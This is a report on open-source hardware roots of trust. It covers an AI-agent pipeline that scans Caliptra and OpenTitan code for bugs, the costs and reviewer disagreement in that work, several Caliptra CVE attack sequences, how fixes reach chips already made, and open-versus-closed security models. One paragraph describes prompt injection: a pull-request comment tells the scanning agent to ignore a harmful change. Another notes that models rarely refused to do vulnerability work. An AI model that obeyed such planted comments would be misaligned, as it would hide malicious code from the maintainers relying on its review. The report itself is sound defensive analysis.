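Language models give varying answers to the same question, so two scans of the same code can produce different lists of issues. The researchers ran MJOLNIR with Flash five times on Caliptra's runtime firmware and found 25 distinct issues. Three appeared in every run, and 16 appeared in only one.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few visits. If many species turn up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. One of their standard formulas, Chao's estimator, uses the number of issues seen in exactly one run (16) and in exactly two (5):

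25 + (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 45

By this rough estimate, the same tool and model could still have found at least 20 more issues after five runs. The estimate excludes bugs that the tool can never find. Some of the issues may be false, because maintainers did not judge the findings from the last two runs.

Repeats also inflate the headline total. Of the 64 confirmed findings, 37 come from nine runs on the runtime firmware, and the researchers counted a bug again each time a run found it. They treated findings as the same issue if they were in the same file and within ten lines of each other. By that rule, Flash's 24 confirmed findings are 16 issues. The 37 findings represent between 16 and 27 issues, depending on how far the other models' confirmed findings overlap with Flash's, and all 64 represent between 43 and 54.

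### When maintainers disagree

One maintainer judged all 138 findings selected for review, a second judged 56 of them, and a third judged nine of those 56. On findings with more than one judgment, pairs of reviewers agreed 51% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means reviewers disagree more often than chance would predict. For example, of the ten findings in Caliptra's MCU code, two maintainers both accepted seven, both rejected one and split on two, so the observed disagreement was 0.2. Of their 20 judgments, 16 were "real" and 4 were "false", so two judgments drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19), or about 0.34. Alpha is therefore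 1 − 0.2/0.34, or about 0.41. The maintainers agreed on 80% of the findings, but much of that agreement was likely by chance because both accepted most of them.

The reviewers disagreed on about half of the 56 runtime findings, roughly as often as expected by chance, which gives the value of −0.04 mentioned earlier. That value is too close to zero to show that they systematically contradicted each other. There were also fewer than 26 separate disputes, because half of the 26 disputed findings concerned just two places in the code, which several runs had reported.

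The disagreement makes the precision figures less certain. The first reviewer, the more lenient of the two main ones, was the only one to judge 82 of the 138 findings. Of Flash's 24 "real" findings, 18 were undisputed, and the researchers settled the other six themselves. If they had rejected all six, precision would have been 75%, though the single agents' scores might also have fallen. Leaving out every disputed finding keeps MJOLNIR at 100% (18 of 18) but raises the best single agent to 81.8%, so MJOLNIR's lead is smaller than in the headline comparison.

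### What a scan costs

A run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost between $7.62 and $180.03, depending on the model. Flash had the lowest price per word but cost the most to run. It kept opening files and searching the code, so it read more than five times as much text as Argon in each run, and it could reuse less of what it had already read. Flash and Argon both took about two hours. Sonnet finished in six minutes, but it looked up little of the surrounding code and rejected 97% of its own candidate findings.

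Scanning all six targets once with Flash cost about $590. NCC Group's review of Caliptra took 30 person-days, which would cost far more. However, this comparison overstates the savings from using agents, because the $590 does not include the time that maintainers spent judging the findings or will spend fixing them. NCC Group's consultants also explained the consequences of each flaw and checked the repairs.

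### Scanning each proposed change

Three root-of-trust repositories now run MJOLNIR on pull requests, which are proposed changes to the public code. It scanned more than 800 pull requests in four months. In this mode, it examines only the changed files and ignores older bugs in functions that the change does not touch. It can post its findings as comments on the pull request.

A bug that a developer fixes at this stage never reaches a release, so it needs no embargo or advisory. Catching bugs this early is especially useful for boot ROM and RTL. The 800 scans show that the projects use the tool, but MacDonald and colleagues do not report how many bugs the scans caught or how many false alarms developers had to read, so it is unclear how much the tool helps.

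An attacker could also influence the search by submitting a pull request that contains a harmful change and a code comment instructing the agent to ignore the change, a technique known as prompt injection. The researchers assume that this does not happen in their tests, but they warn that the assumption may fail for changes from untrusted contributors. They intend the tool to supplement human review.

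### Whether this counts as outside scrutiny

Most of the researchers who ran the search were insiders, since four of the five did the work while at Google. One of those four, Carl Lundin, gives Caliptra as his affiliation. Another, Miguel Osorio, also worked on SYNFI, the tool used to search OpenTitan's circuits for weak fault protection. The CHIPS Alliance hosts the code for MJOLNIR, Caliptra and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers decided which findings were real.

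The agents used commercial models and worked from the public source code and test tools, without a chip. An outsider could repeat the search for a few hundred dollars, whereas only the vendor or someone under a nondisclosure agreement could do the same with closed source code. The hardest part for an outsider would be deciding which findings were real, since even Caliptra's maintainers could not agree on that.

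The study is therefore closer to an internal review with unusually open methods than to independent scrutiny. It is more informative than most internal reviews because the researchers published their misses, their costs and the reviewers' disagreement. But outsiders cannot check the severity of the confirmed findings or count the duplicates exactly until the researchers release details of the new bugs, some of which may be in chips that nobody can repair.

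### Cheap search for attackers and defenders

Attackers can read the same public code and run the same tools. They need less precision because they can discard false alarms in private, so the $4.60 agent may suit them better than the $180 pipeline. AI models' built-in safeguards are only a small obstacle. In 34 runs, the models refused just 11 times to look for a bug, review one or write a test for it. The risk is already real for ordinary software. EE Times reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had confirmed the first case of an attacker using an exploit developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw.

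MacDonald and colleagues argue that the benefits of publishing their tool outweigh the risk, because attackers can already get similar help from general-purpose models and other public tools. Defenders have the advantage of searching before release, but they have to search repeatedly to keep it. Suppose each scan has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular bug. A defender who runs five scans will still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and an attacker might then find it on the first try. After 20 scans, the chance of missing it is about 1%. At Argon's price, 20 scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware would cost about $620, which is affordable for a company that makes data-center processors. More scans do not help with bugs that the tool cannot detect at all.

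Two teams have separately found the same old flaw in other boot code. EDK II is the open-source basis of most computers' UEFI firmware, which runs before the operating system starts. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), a Google team using Gemini models found a critical bug in EDK II's network-boot code in May. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same bug in early September, working from the source code alone. In a laboratory, Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot switched on. The code had been public for years, so openness alone had not exposed the bug. An attacker with a similar model could also have found it. By December, ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) listed three public repositories with exploit code but no reported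 attacks.

#### The load on maintainers

Every report takes up a maintainer's time, even if it is wrong. For several years the main complaint about AI-written reports was that they were worthless. This has begun to change, as suggested by the title of an April 2026 article on the Linux news site LWN, *A flood of useful security reports*. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, published by an AI security firm, reports that the firm's own system found all 12 of the new flaws announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Useful reports can be more work than worthless ones, because somebody has to fix the bugs.

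Delays in handling bug reports can be dangerous. According to a timeline reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws in the programming language PHP and reported them on 24 August 2026. PHP's security team acknowledged the reports four weeks later. In October, copies of a deleted video helped other people develop exploits.

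MJOLNIR reduces the load by merging duplicates, rejecting weak findings and attaching a test that a maintainer can rerun. It can also review and test outsiders' reports in the same way, which could help a project sort the reports it receives. AI can help with repairs too. For the EDK II flaw, Anthropic's model wrote a fix, tests and versions of the fix for older releases, which the company's researchers checked before sending the fix to the maintainers. This was valuable because the affected package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Even so, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

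### Other AI finds in roots of trust

Apart from MJOLNIR's findings, there is little public evidence that AI discovered flaws in a root of trust in 2026. The EDK II bug is a similar case, but it was in firmware that runs on the computer's main processor. A separate root of trust that checked only the firmware's signature would have approved it, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine.

The nearest case in a vendor's own product is AMD's implementation of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys and signs evidence about a computer's software, a process called attestation. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) describes one flaw that could leak secret data and another that could reveal information through timing. Either could let an attacker with high privileges forge attestation. AMD traced the discovery to Intel researchers'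 report on the TPM reference code, and TechSpot mentions no use of AI. Vendors rarely explain how they find flaws in their own products, and MJOLNIR can run with models on a company's own computers, so a closed vendor could use the same kind of search without outsiders knowing.

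## How fixes reach chips that are already made

A fix in a public repository protects a chip only after somebody installs it. Updating mutable firmware takes a newly signed file and sometimes a restart. A fix to the boot ROM or RTL design reaches only chips made afterward, so owners of existing chips have to work around the flaw or accept it.

### The routes that OpenTitan and Caliptra support

The table compares the possible routes, drawing mainly on CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification and MacDonald and colleagues' account of OpenTitan's boot process.

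| Route | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware update | The ROM checks ROM_EXT, which checks the owner's firmware | The ROM checks one bundle containing the FMC and runtime |
| Higher security version number (SVN) | The owner's firmware can ask ROM_EXT to change the minimum version | The ROM compares the firmware's SVN with a counter in fuses |
| New signing key | A change of owner brings new owner keys; the creator's public keys are in one-time memory | Fuses can revoke individual vendor keys |
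| ROM patch in fuses | Designed, but not recommended for chips in use | The ROM specification describes none |
| Restriction elsewhere | Depends on the product | Depends on the integrator's chip |
| New stepping | The chip maker has to produce it | Each integrator has to produce its own |
| Erratum with no repair | Release notes list known issues and workarounds | Advisories list the affected versions |

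#### Signed updates

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner, according to CHIPS Alliance. An owner who fixes a bug in the public source code therefore can't install the fix until the vendor signs it. In OpenTitan, the owner signs everything after ROM_EXT and can fix that code alone.

A Caliptra chip can receive new firmware when it powers up (a cold boot) or while the machine keeps running (a hitless update). A hitless update can change only the runtime. The ROM compares the FMC, the owner's keys and the choice of vendor key with the values it stored at the last cold boot, and it keeps the old firmware if any of them differ. A fix to the FMC therefore requires a cold boot.

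A hitless update changes only the running copy of the firmware. If nobody replaces the copy in the machine's permanent storage, the next restart brings the flaw back. CHIPS Alliance leaves most of the work of delivering and storing updates to other parts of the system.

#### Blocking the old version

Old firmware still has a valid signature after an update, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it. To prevent this, the vendor gives the repaired firmware a higher security version number (SVN), and the operator raises the minimum SVN set in the chip's fuses. The ROM then refuses firmware with an SVN below that minimum. Caliptra's counter must be able to reach at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects operators to use it sparingly.

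Operators have to install the new firmware before raising the minimum version. Otherwise, the ROM will reject the old firmware still in storage at the next restart, and the machine will need recovery. Raising the minimum also prevents operators from going back to the old version if the new one malfunctions, an ability that CHIPS Alliance calls critical for the largest data-center operators. Vendors can switch off Caliptra's version check and use a separate platform root of trust to check versions instead.

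Caliptra's maintainers are supposed to raise the firmware's security version number (SVN) when they fix a security-critical flaw. But in May 2026, the table in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* listed an SVN of 0 for the firmware in every release line from 1.0 to 2.1. Unless an integrator had set a higher number, a device with the newest firmware in its line would also have accepted the older versions.

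The SVN also protects secrets that have to survive an update. Caliptra derives each key from the key for the next higher SVN, using a calculation that is impractical to reverse. If the highest possible SVN were 128, the ROM would apply the calculation 124 times to get the key for SVN 4, and 125 times for SVN 3. Firmware with SVN 4 could apply it once more to get the SVN 3 key and read the older version's data, but firmware with SVN 3 could not derive the SVN 4 key.

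After a hitless update, the ROM provides keys only for the lowest SVN that has run since power-up. A machine that started with vulnerable firmware must restart before it can use the new version's key. Otherwise, malicious code left over from the old version could obtain that key.

#### Revoking a signing key

Each Caliptra bundle identifies the vendor keys that signed it. A chip recognizes up to four conventional vendor keys, plus either 32 or four post-quantum keys, depending on the signature scheme. Burning one fuse disables one key permanently.

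Revocation is mainly a response to a stolen key. It can also block old firmware, because the ROM will reject every image that depends on the revoked key, whatever its SVN. Before revoking a key, the vendor has to sign the current firmware with another key and install it on the machines. This also takes a cold boot, because the choice of key can't change during a hitless update. A vendor with four conventional keys has one left after doing this three times.

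#### Moving boot code out of the ROM

Arm's RSE, another root of trust for processors, keeps part of its permanent boot code outside the ROM. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE ROM Release 2024-04-08* (2024) describes how the ROM loads a second boot stage from one-time programmable memory and checks it against a stored hash. A manufacturer that finds a bug in the second stage can write a corrected version into new chips without changing the manufacturing masks. Chips that already contain the faulty version keep it, and fixing a bug in the ROM itself still requires new masks.

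### Three flaws in Caliptra

Three of Caliptra's 2026 CVEs need different repairs because one is only in mutable firmware, one is only in the ROM and one is in both.

| CVE | Affected ROM | Repaired ROM | Affected firmware | Repaired firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6458 | None | – | 2.0.0–2.0.1, 2.1.0 | 2.0.2, 2.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-11835 | 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 2.1.2 | None | – |
| CVE-2026-11836 | 2.0.0–2.0.2, 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 2.0.3, 2.1.2 | 2.0.0–2.0.1, 2.1.0 | 2.0.2, 2.1.1 |

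For the first flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) lists only the affected versions, so the table gives the next version in each release line as the repaired one.

#### CVE-2026-6458: an incomplete authentication tag

AES-GCM encrypts a message and produces a tag that lets the recipient detect changes. To calculate the tag, it keeps a running value *Y*, which starts at zero and changes with each 16-byte block of encrypted data *C*:

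Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ XOR Cᵢ) · H

*H* is a secret value derived from the key, and the dot stands for a special kind of multiplication. The final *Y* should depend on every block.

Caliptra's firmware can process a long message in several calls. If the sender included no associated data, which is unencrypted data that the tag also covers, the firmware failed to save *Y* after the first call. Suppose a message has four blocks and the first call processes two of them. The tag then depends only on blocks 3 and 4, so an attacker can change blocks 1 and 2 without detection. The attacker doesn't need the key to make a useful change, because flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted message.

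An integrator has to test the repaired runtime on its own chip, sign it and send it to customers. If the release leaves the FMC unchanged, operators can install it without a restart. Until the fix is installed, software that uses this service could avoid the bug by always including some associated data, if the sender and recipient agree on it.

The integrator may also have to give stored messages new tags. The old firmware produced incorrect tags, so the repaired firmware will probably reject messages that the old version encrypted in this way. The update can't show whether anyone changed those messages earlier.

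The owner of an existing chip can fix the problem completely for future messages by installing the vendor's update. If the vendor has given the new firmware a higher security version number (SVN), raising the minimum SVN would then block the old firmware.

#### CVE-2026-11835: firmware that changes after the check

When Caliptra runs in subsystem mode, alongside its companion microcontroller, the MCU, the ROM reads a hitless update from a staging area, a region of memory outside Caliptra. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the ROM accepted a staging address without comparing it with the one set in the chip's configuration. An attacker who controls the MCU's firmware could use this as follows:

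1. The attacker puts a genuine, signed update in memory that the MCU can still write to.
2. The attacker gives the ROM that address.
3. The ROM checks the update and records its hash.
4. The attacker replaces the code in the staging area.
5. The ROM copies the new code into Caliptra's instruction memory and runs it.

Attestation would normally expose the malicious code, but here the device continues to report the hash of the genuine update.

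ROM 2.1.2 contains the Caliptra maintainers' fix and is the first version that the CVE record lists as unaffected. The machine-readable data in OSV list 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. An integrator that relied on the "fixed" entry could send a new chip to the factory with the flaw.

For chips already made, an integrator has to remove one of the conditions for the attack. The attacker needs control of the MCU, and both the MCU and Caliptra must be able to reach the same unprotected memory. If the chip has adjustable filters on its internal bus, the integrator could limit Caliptra to a protected staging area. This isn't possible if the access rules are fixed in the circuit. The MCU's firmware must not be able to undo the restriction, or an attacker who controls the MCU could switch the filter off.

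Updating the runtime firmware to version 2.1.1 also helps by closing one way of taking over the MCU, the verification bypass in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026). It doesn't close any others or repair the ROM.

An owner can install that runtime and any restriction the integrator supplies. Avoiding hitless updates isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the MCU could start one. Powering the machine off and on should remove the malicious code from Caliptra, since the ROM loads and checks the firmware again through a path the CVE doesn't cover. But an attacker who regains control of the MCU afterward can repeat the attack.

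#### CVE-2026-11836: a debug token that works on the wrong chip

Engineers sometimes have to open the debug interface of a production chip, for example to investigate a failure. Caliptra first sends its device identifier and a random 384-bit challenge. The integrator's signing service signs both values and the level of access, and the engineer returns the signed token to the chip.

In the affected versions, Caliptra checked the signatures but not whether the identifier in the token was its own. An engineer with permission to debug only chip A could therefore open chip B by taking the challenge from B, requesting a token that names A, and giving that token to B. B would accept it because the signatures and the challenge were valid.

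The flaw has a limited effect, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), which reproduces the CVE record. An attacker needs access to the signing service, both chips must trust the same debug keys, and the random challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old token.

The same function was in both the ROM and the mutable firmware, so integrators need two fixes. Updating the firmware corrects only the firmware's copy. The ROM can process a debug request after a reset, before it loads any firmware, so a chip with the old ROM remains vulnerable even with the latest runtime.

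An integrator can reduce the risk for existing chips by changing how its signing service works. It should assume that any token can open every chip that trusts the same keys, and give access only to people who are allowed to debug all of those chips. For later chips with the old ROM, it could use different debug keys for each customer or product, so that fewer chips trust the same keys.

Owners can't change the signing service, but they can reject a chip whose debug interface is open. Caliptra clears its secrets when debugging is switched on, and the certificate for its first mutable code (FMC) records the debug state. A remote verifier can then detect an unlocked chip after its next boot, even if the token that unlocked it was meant for a different chip.

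### Why attestation does not reveal a repaired ROM

A remote verifier can tell repaired mutable firmware from the old version by its hash. But no earlier code measures the ROM, because the ROM runs first. The certificate that Caliptra's ROM creates for the FMC contains a hash of the FMC, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't list a hash of the ROM among the certificate's contents. A chip with ROM 2.1.1 and a chip with ROM 2.1.2 can therefore send certificates with the same measurements.

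The runtime firmware could report the ROM's version in a separate message, which would help an owner inventory healthy machines. But an attacker who has exploited CVE-2026-11835 controls the runtime firmware and could make it report the repaired ROM's version.

A verifier can learn more from the manufacturer's certificate for the individual chip, which identifies the chip by serial number. The manufacturer could match that number with its production records to find the stepping and ROM version. It could also add this information to the certificate at the factory, since the format allows extra fields. Caliptra's fuses also have space for a 16-bit stepping number, but the listed fields of the certificates Caliptra creates do not include it.

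The verifier can also check several things about the firmware:

- **The hashes of the FMC and runtime.** In April 2026, the Caliptra developer swenson (2026), in *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py*, added tables with the hashes of every official release. A match identifies the release, as long as the integrator uses the official build. The tables include ROM hashes as well, which help someone who can read the ROM directly.
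- **The two SVNs.** The FMC's certificate contains both the firmware's SVN and the minimum in the fuses, so a verifier can see whether the operator has blocked older versions.
- **The debug state.** The same certificate shows whether the debug interface was open at boot.
- **The update history.** Caliptra keeps a cumulative hash that changes with every update since power-up. A machine that went from version A through B to C has a different value from one that went straight from A to C.

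The update history can show that a machine once ran a bad version, even if it now runs a good one. But in the check that CHIPS Alliance describes, the runtime firmware reads the cumulative hash and puts it in a certificate. Malicious code that replaced a genuine runtime through CVE-2026-11835 would have the genuine version's key, so it could put a false history in the certificate. For that flaw, the manufacturer's production records are more reliable than anything the runtime reports.

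### From the public patch to the machine

A Caliptra firmware fix typically has to pass through several organizations:

1. **The project** repairs each release line that it supports.
2. **The integrator** tests the new version with its own chip and signs it.
3. **The server maker** adds it to the update package for each affected model.
4. **The operator** tests the package, adds the owner's signature and schedules the installation.
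5. **The machine** runs the new firmware and stores it for the next restart. The operator can then raise the minimum SVN.

A fix has to be released as more than one patch. CHIPS Alliance lists 2.0 firmware for chips with a 2.0 ROM and 2.1 firmware for chips with a 2.1 ROM, so version 2.1.1 does not replace 2.0.2. The older 1.2 firmware also runs on chips with a 1.0 or 1.1 ROM, so their owners can receive later firmware without new hardware.

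A fix is most likely to stall at the integrator. CHIPS Alliance's *DAC Caliptra 2025* (2025) says anyone can integrate the design, and the license doesn't require companies to tell the project. The maintainers may therefore be unable to contact everyone who needs a fix, during an embargo or afterwards. If an integrator goes out of business or stops supporting a chip, nobody else can provide the vendor's signature.

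Server makers and operators also have reasons to wait. A faulty update to a root of trust can stop a machine from starting, so they need to test each update on every type of hardware they use. Hitless updates make installation less disruptive, but a change to the FMC or the signing key still requires restarting every machine. There are no public figures for how long Caliptra fixes take to pass through these stages.

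A ROM fix reaches customers only in new chips. The integrator has to put the new ROM into its next design, have the chips made and persuade customers to buy them. It may also have to change the circuit around the ROM. CHIPS Alliance says a 2.0 chip should use RTL 2.0.2 or later because the ROM depends on it, so an integrator with older RTL would have to update the RTL as well.

#### Which products are affected

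No public list shows which shipping chips contain the affected Caliptra versions. The CVE records list ROM and firmware versions but no products, and the project's release page doesn't list the companies that use each version. A server's owner may therefore know that it contains Caliptra but not whether any of these flaws apply to it.

Both ROM flaws occur only in subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance's *hardware spec* lists that mode and production debug unlock among the additions in version 2.0, so chips based on Caliptra 1.x should not have either flaw. The flaws should also be absent from 2.x chips that use the older "passive" mode, in which the surrounding chip loads Caliptra's firmware.

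For other chips, the owner has to ask the manufacturer for the ROM version, the runtime version and the operating mode. For CVE-2026-11835, the owner also needs to know which memory the MCU can write to during an update.

### Repairs that needed new silicon

#### OpenTitan's two tape-outs

OpenTitan's developers corrected several weaknesses by making a second version of Earl Grey. They first sent a design to the factory for engineering samples, which let them test real chips, and then revised it for production. Release notes from lowRISC list the changes, including these:

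| Engineering samples | Production design |
|---|---|
| Simple shift registers generated masks for AES and KMAC | A stream cipher called Bivium generates them, so an attacker can't find the generator's state by brute force |
| The public keys for post-quantum signatures were in the boot ROM | The keys are in one-time memory |
| Testers could temporarily unlock a blank chip | The developers disabled this feature |
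| One block did not send all of its recoverable alerts to the alert handler | The developers corrected the missing alerts |
| The public-key accelerator could misread invalid life cycle signals | It treats anything other than a valid "on" as "off", except for signals that report an emergency |

The developers could correct the alerts and signals only by changing the circuit. Moving the keys lets the manufacturer put different keys into new chips without paying for new masks.

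An erratum can lead to a hardware fix in a later version of a chip, as it did for a smaller bug in Earl Grey. The chip has a block that monitors an analog voltage while most of the chip is asleep. In the engineering samples, this block could get stuck in a mode that used much more power. lowRISC announced that it would not correct the circuit in those samples and recommended a software setting that made the problem less likely. The production design has a corrected circuit.

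The second tape-out also included many changes that weren't repairs, such as support for longer hashes and a smaller circuit for scrambling flash memory, so engineers had to verify large parts of the design again. The engineering samples kept the old circuits.

#### Raspberry Pi's RP2350

The RP2350 is a low-cost microcontroller from the British company Raspberry Pi. The source code of its boot ROM and the design of one of its two types of processor core are public, but the full chip design is not. After a public contest exposed weaknesses in the chip's secure boot, the company made a new stepping (a revised version of the chip).

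Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 in August 2024 as stepping A2. It had already planned a hacking contest with the security training company Hextree. Hackaday's *Can You Hack The RP2350?* (2024) explains that contestants had to extract a 128-bit secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which was protected by secure boot and a separate lock. The prize was initially $10,000, with a deadline of 7 September.

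One successful attack used fault injection against the boot ROM. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the function that restarts the chip relied on other code to check the requested boot mode beforehand. If a fault made the processor skip one of two particular instructions, the chip restarted in a dangerous mode that should have been blocked. The researcher who found this described months of work and many dead ends.

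Raspberry Pi announced stepping A4 in July 2025, about 11 months after the chip's release. heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* describes it as a "metal spin", a revision that changes the chip's metal wiring layers. The main fixes, as listed in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* and Elektor's *RP2350 A4 stepping*, were these:

| Erratum | Problem in A2 | Repair in A4 |
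|---|---|---|
| 9 | Current leaked at the chip's input pins | A changed pin circuit |
| 16 | One-time memory could misbehave when it lost power | A changed circuit around the memory |
| 20, 21 and 24 | The contest revealed vulnerabilities in the boot ROM | A corrected boot ROM with additional defenses |

The first problem was an ordinary electrical fault, but the others affected security. heise online reports that A4 corrected most, but not all, of the chip's known weaknesses.

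The new stepping did not fix chips that had already been sold. Raspberry Pi had sold over half a million Pico 2 and Pico 2 W boards by then, according to the announcement geerlingguy quotes in *RP2350 Microcontroller Updates*. Most of those boards probably have the old boot ROM. Their owners can replace the boards or keep attackers away from them.

Replacing an RP2350 is easier than replacing a data-center processor. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025) reports that the A4 version is a drop-in replacement, so a manufacturer can put it on the same circuit board. The new chips are marked RP2350A0A4 or RP2350B0A4, so someone holding the board can see that it has the repaired version.

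When it released A4, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the AES software that decrypts the chip's firmware. It later extended the contest because nobody had won.

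## Whether openness has found more flaws than closed review

The record so far only partly supports the argument, made by supporters of open hardware, that publishing a design makes it safer because more people can look for its mistakes. Outsiders have found serious flaws in closed security chips that laboratories had certified, in one case after 14 years. But OpenTitan's and Caliptra's own engineers and partners found most of the known flaws in those open designs. Vendors of closed chips rarely publish enough for a direct comparison.

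### The many-eyes claim

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson quotes the best-known version of the argument for openness, from the programmer Eric Raymond: "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". A mistake that one reader misses may be obvious to another, so enough readers should find almost every bug. Opponents reply that attackers can read the source code too.

Under a principle of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, designers should assume that the enemy knows how a system works, so that its security depends only on a secret key. A root of trust built this way should remain secure after its design is published, but publication does not guarantee that anyone will study the design.

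### Anderson's model

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He used reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how software improves as testers find and remove bugs.

In this theory, random testing triggers each bug *i* at its own rate, Eᵢ. The chance that testers have still not found the bug after time *t* is e^(−Eᵢt), which falls quickly for an easy bug and slowly for a hard one. Testers therefore tend to remove the easy bugs first. Anderson and two colleagues added up the effect of the remaining bugs and found that the system's overall failure rate, *E*, follows a simple rule over a wide range of times:

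E ≈ K/t

*K* depends on how good the code was at the start. If *K* is 1, a system tested for 10,000 hours will run for about 10,000 more, on average, before it fails. In security, the time to failure is roughly the time an attacker needs to find a flaw.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker's rate of success falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also work without the source code, their *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours with it. The two effects cancel:

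K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses a λ of 5, a *K* of 1 and 10,000 hours of testing.

| Who has the source code | Value of the testing | Time an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 hours | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours |
| Only the defenders | 10,000 hours | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 hours |

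The last row describes a closed vendor whose own engineers test with the source code. Anderson expects the vendor's advantage to shrink once a product reaches many outside testers. In the model, each hour of outside testing adds one hour to the time an attacker needs, whether the system is open or closed. After a million hours of outside testing, the totals would be almost equal, at 1,010,000 hours for the open system and 1,050,000 for the closed one.

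But few people test roots of trust, so a closed vendor's advantage could last. In this example, the open design would have to attract 40,000 more hours of outside testing than the closed one to catch up. NCC Group spent 30 person-days, or about 240 hours, on Caliptra. By this reasoning, publication is worthwhile only if it attracts much more testing than a closed design would receive, or better testing.

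#### Conditions that favor one side

The model assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical analysis, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that developers fix them immediately. Anderson lists many ways real systems differ from these assumptions, and several apply to roots of trust.

Bugs often come in groups, and whoever notices the pattern first, attacker or defender, gains the most. For about 20 years, few outsiders paid attention to the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Caliptra's missing privilege checks were also a group. Anyone who knew that one command lacked the check could look for the same mistake in the others.

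A large number of rare bugs favors attackers. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has already removed the attacker's bug is about 0.1%.

Human motives may favor open designs. Programmers may work more carefully if they expect strangers to read their code, which would lower *K*. Anderson also argues that hostile outsiders often find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. In his team's experience, security vendors preferred to keep quiet about bugs and fixed them only when forced by publicity.

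The assumption that bugs are fixed immediately fails for a boot ROM, because a bug found after a chip is made can't be removed from that chip. Attackers, however, can keep searching. With the numbers above, an open ROM would withstand about 10,000 hours of searching and a closed one about 50,000, and later testing could not improve either figure for existing chips. Openness makes a ROM safer mainly if people examine it before tape-out, or if the manufacturer uses their findings in the next chip.

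### Serious flaws in closed chips

Outsiders have repeatedly found flaws in closed roots of trust and similar security chips. The times in the table run from the earliest known affected product to public disclosure. Where the table gives "up to", the flaw may have appeared after the product did.

| Flaw and year disclosed | Finder | Time on the market | Certification | Repair for existing devices |
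|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, Infineon chips (2017) | Masaryk University and partners | At least 5 years | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+ | Updates for many products; new keys or replacement for others |
| TPM-FAIL, Intel firmware TPM (2019) | University researchers | Up to about 6 years | Not reported | Firmware update |
| TPM-FAIL, STMicroelectronics TPM (2019) | The same researchers | Not reported | Common Criteria EAL 4+ | The maker produced a corrected version |
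| checkm8, Apple boot ROM (2019) | A researcher known as axi0mX | Up to 8 years | Not reported | None |
| CVE-2022-20233, Google Titan M (2022) | Quarkslab | Up to 4 years | Not reported | Firmware update |
| EUCLEAK, Infineon chips (2024) | NinjaLab | 14 years | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations | Impossible for most devices |
| EntrySign, AMD processors (2025) | Google researchers | Up to 8 years | Not reported | Not reported |
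| RMPocalypse, AMD Secure Processor (2025) | ETH Zurich | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

#### Infineon's certified chips

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) is the strongest case against relying on closed expert review. It describes a flaw in Infineon's secure elements, small chips that protect keys in products such as passports and login devices. Each time such a chip signs a message with a common method called ECDSA, it generates a secret number and computes its modular inverse. In Infineon's software, the time this took depended on the secret number. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes and then calculated its long-term key in about a day.

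The certified experts at the evaluation laboratories had access to the source code but did not recognize the danger. Roche, who had no such access, first studied a smart card that contained a similar chip and let him run his own programs. His project took two years, with long breaks, and he had given it up entirely by mid-2023. After he returned to it, he spent most of his time reconstructing Infineon's algorithm from the recordings, and the rest went quickly. Source code would have shown him the algorithm immediately, so secrecy slowed him down, which is consistent with Anderson's λ.

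Closed source code also made the repair harder to check. Infineon offered Roche a chip with corrected software, but he declined because he could not properly verify the correction without the code. He left that task to the evaluation laboratories. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency needed new certificates with updated software. Other researchers could test Roche's published method, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes NCC Group's work to reproduce the attack.

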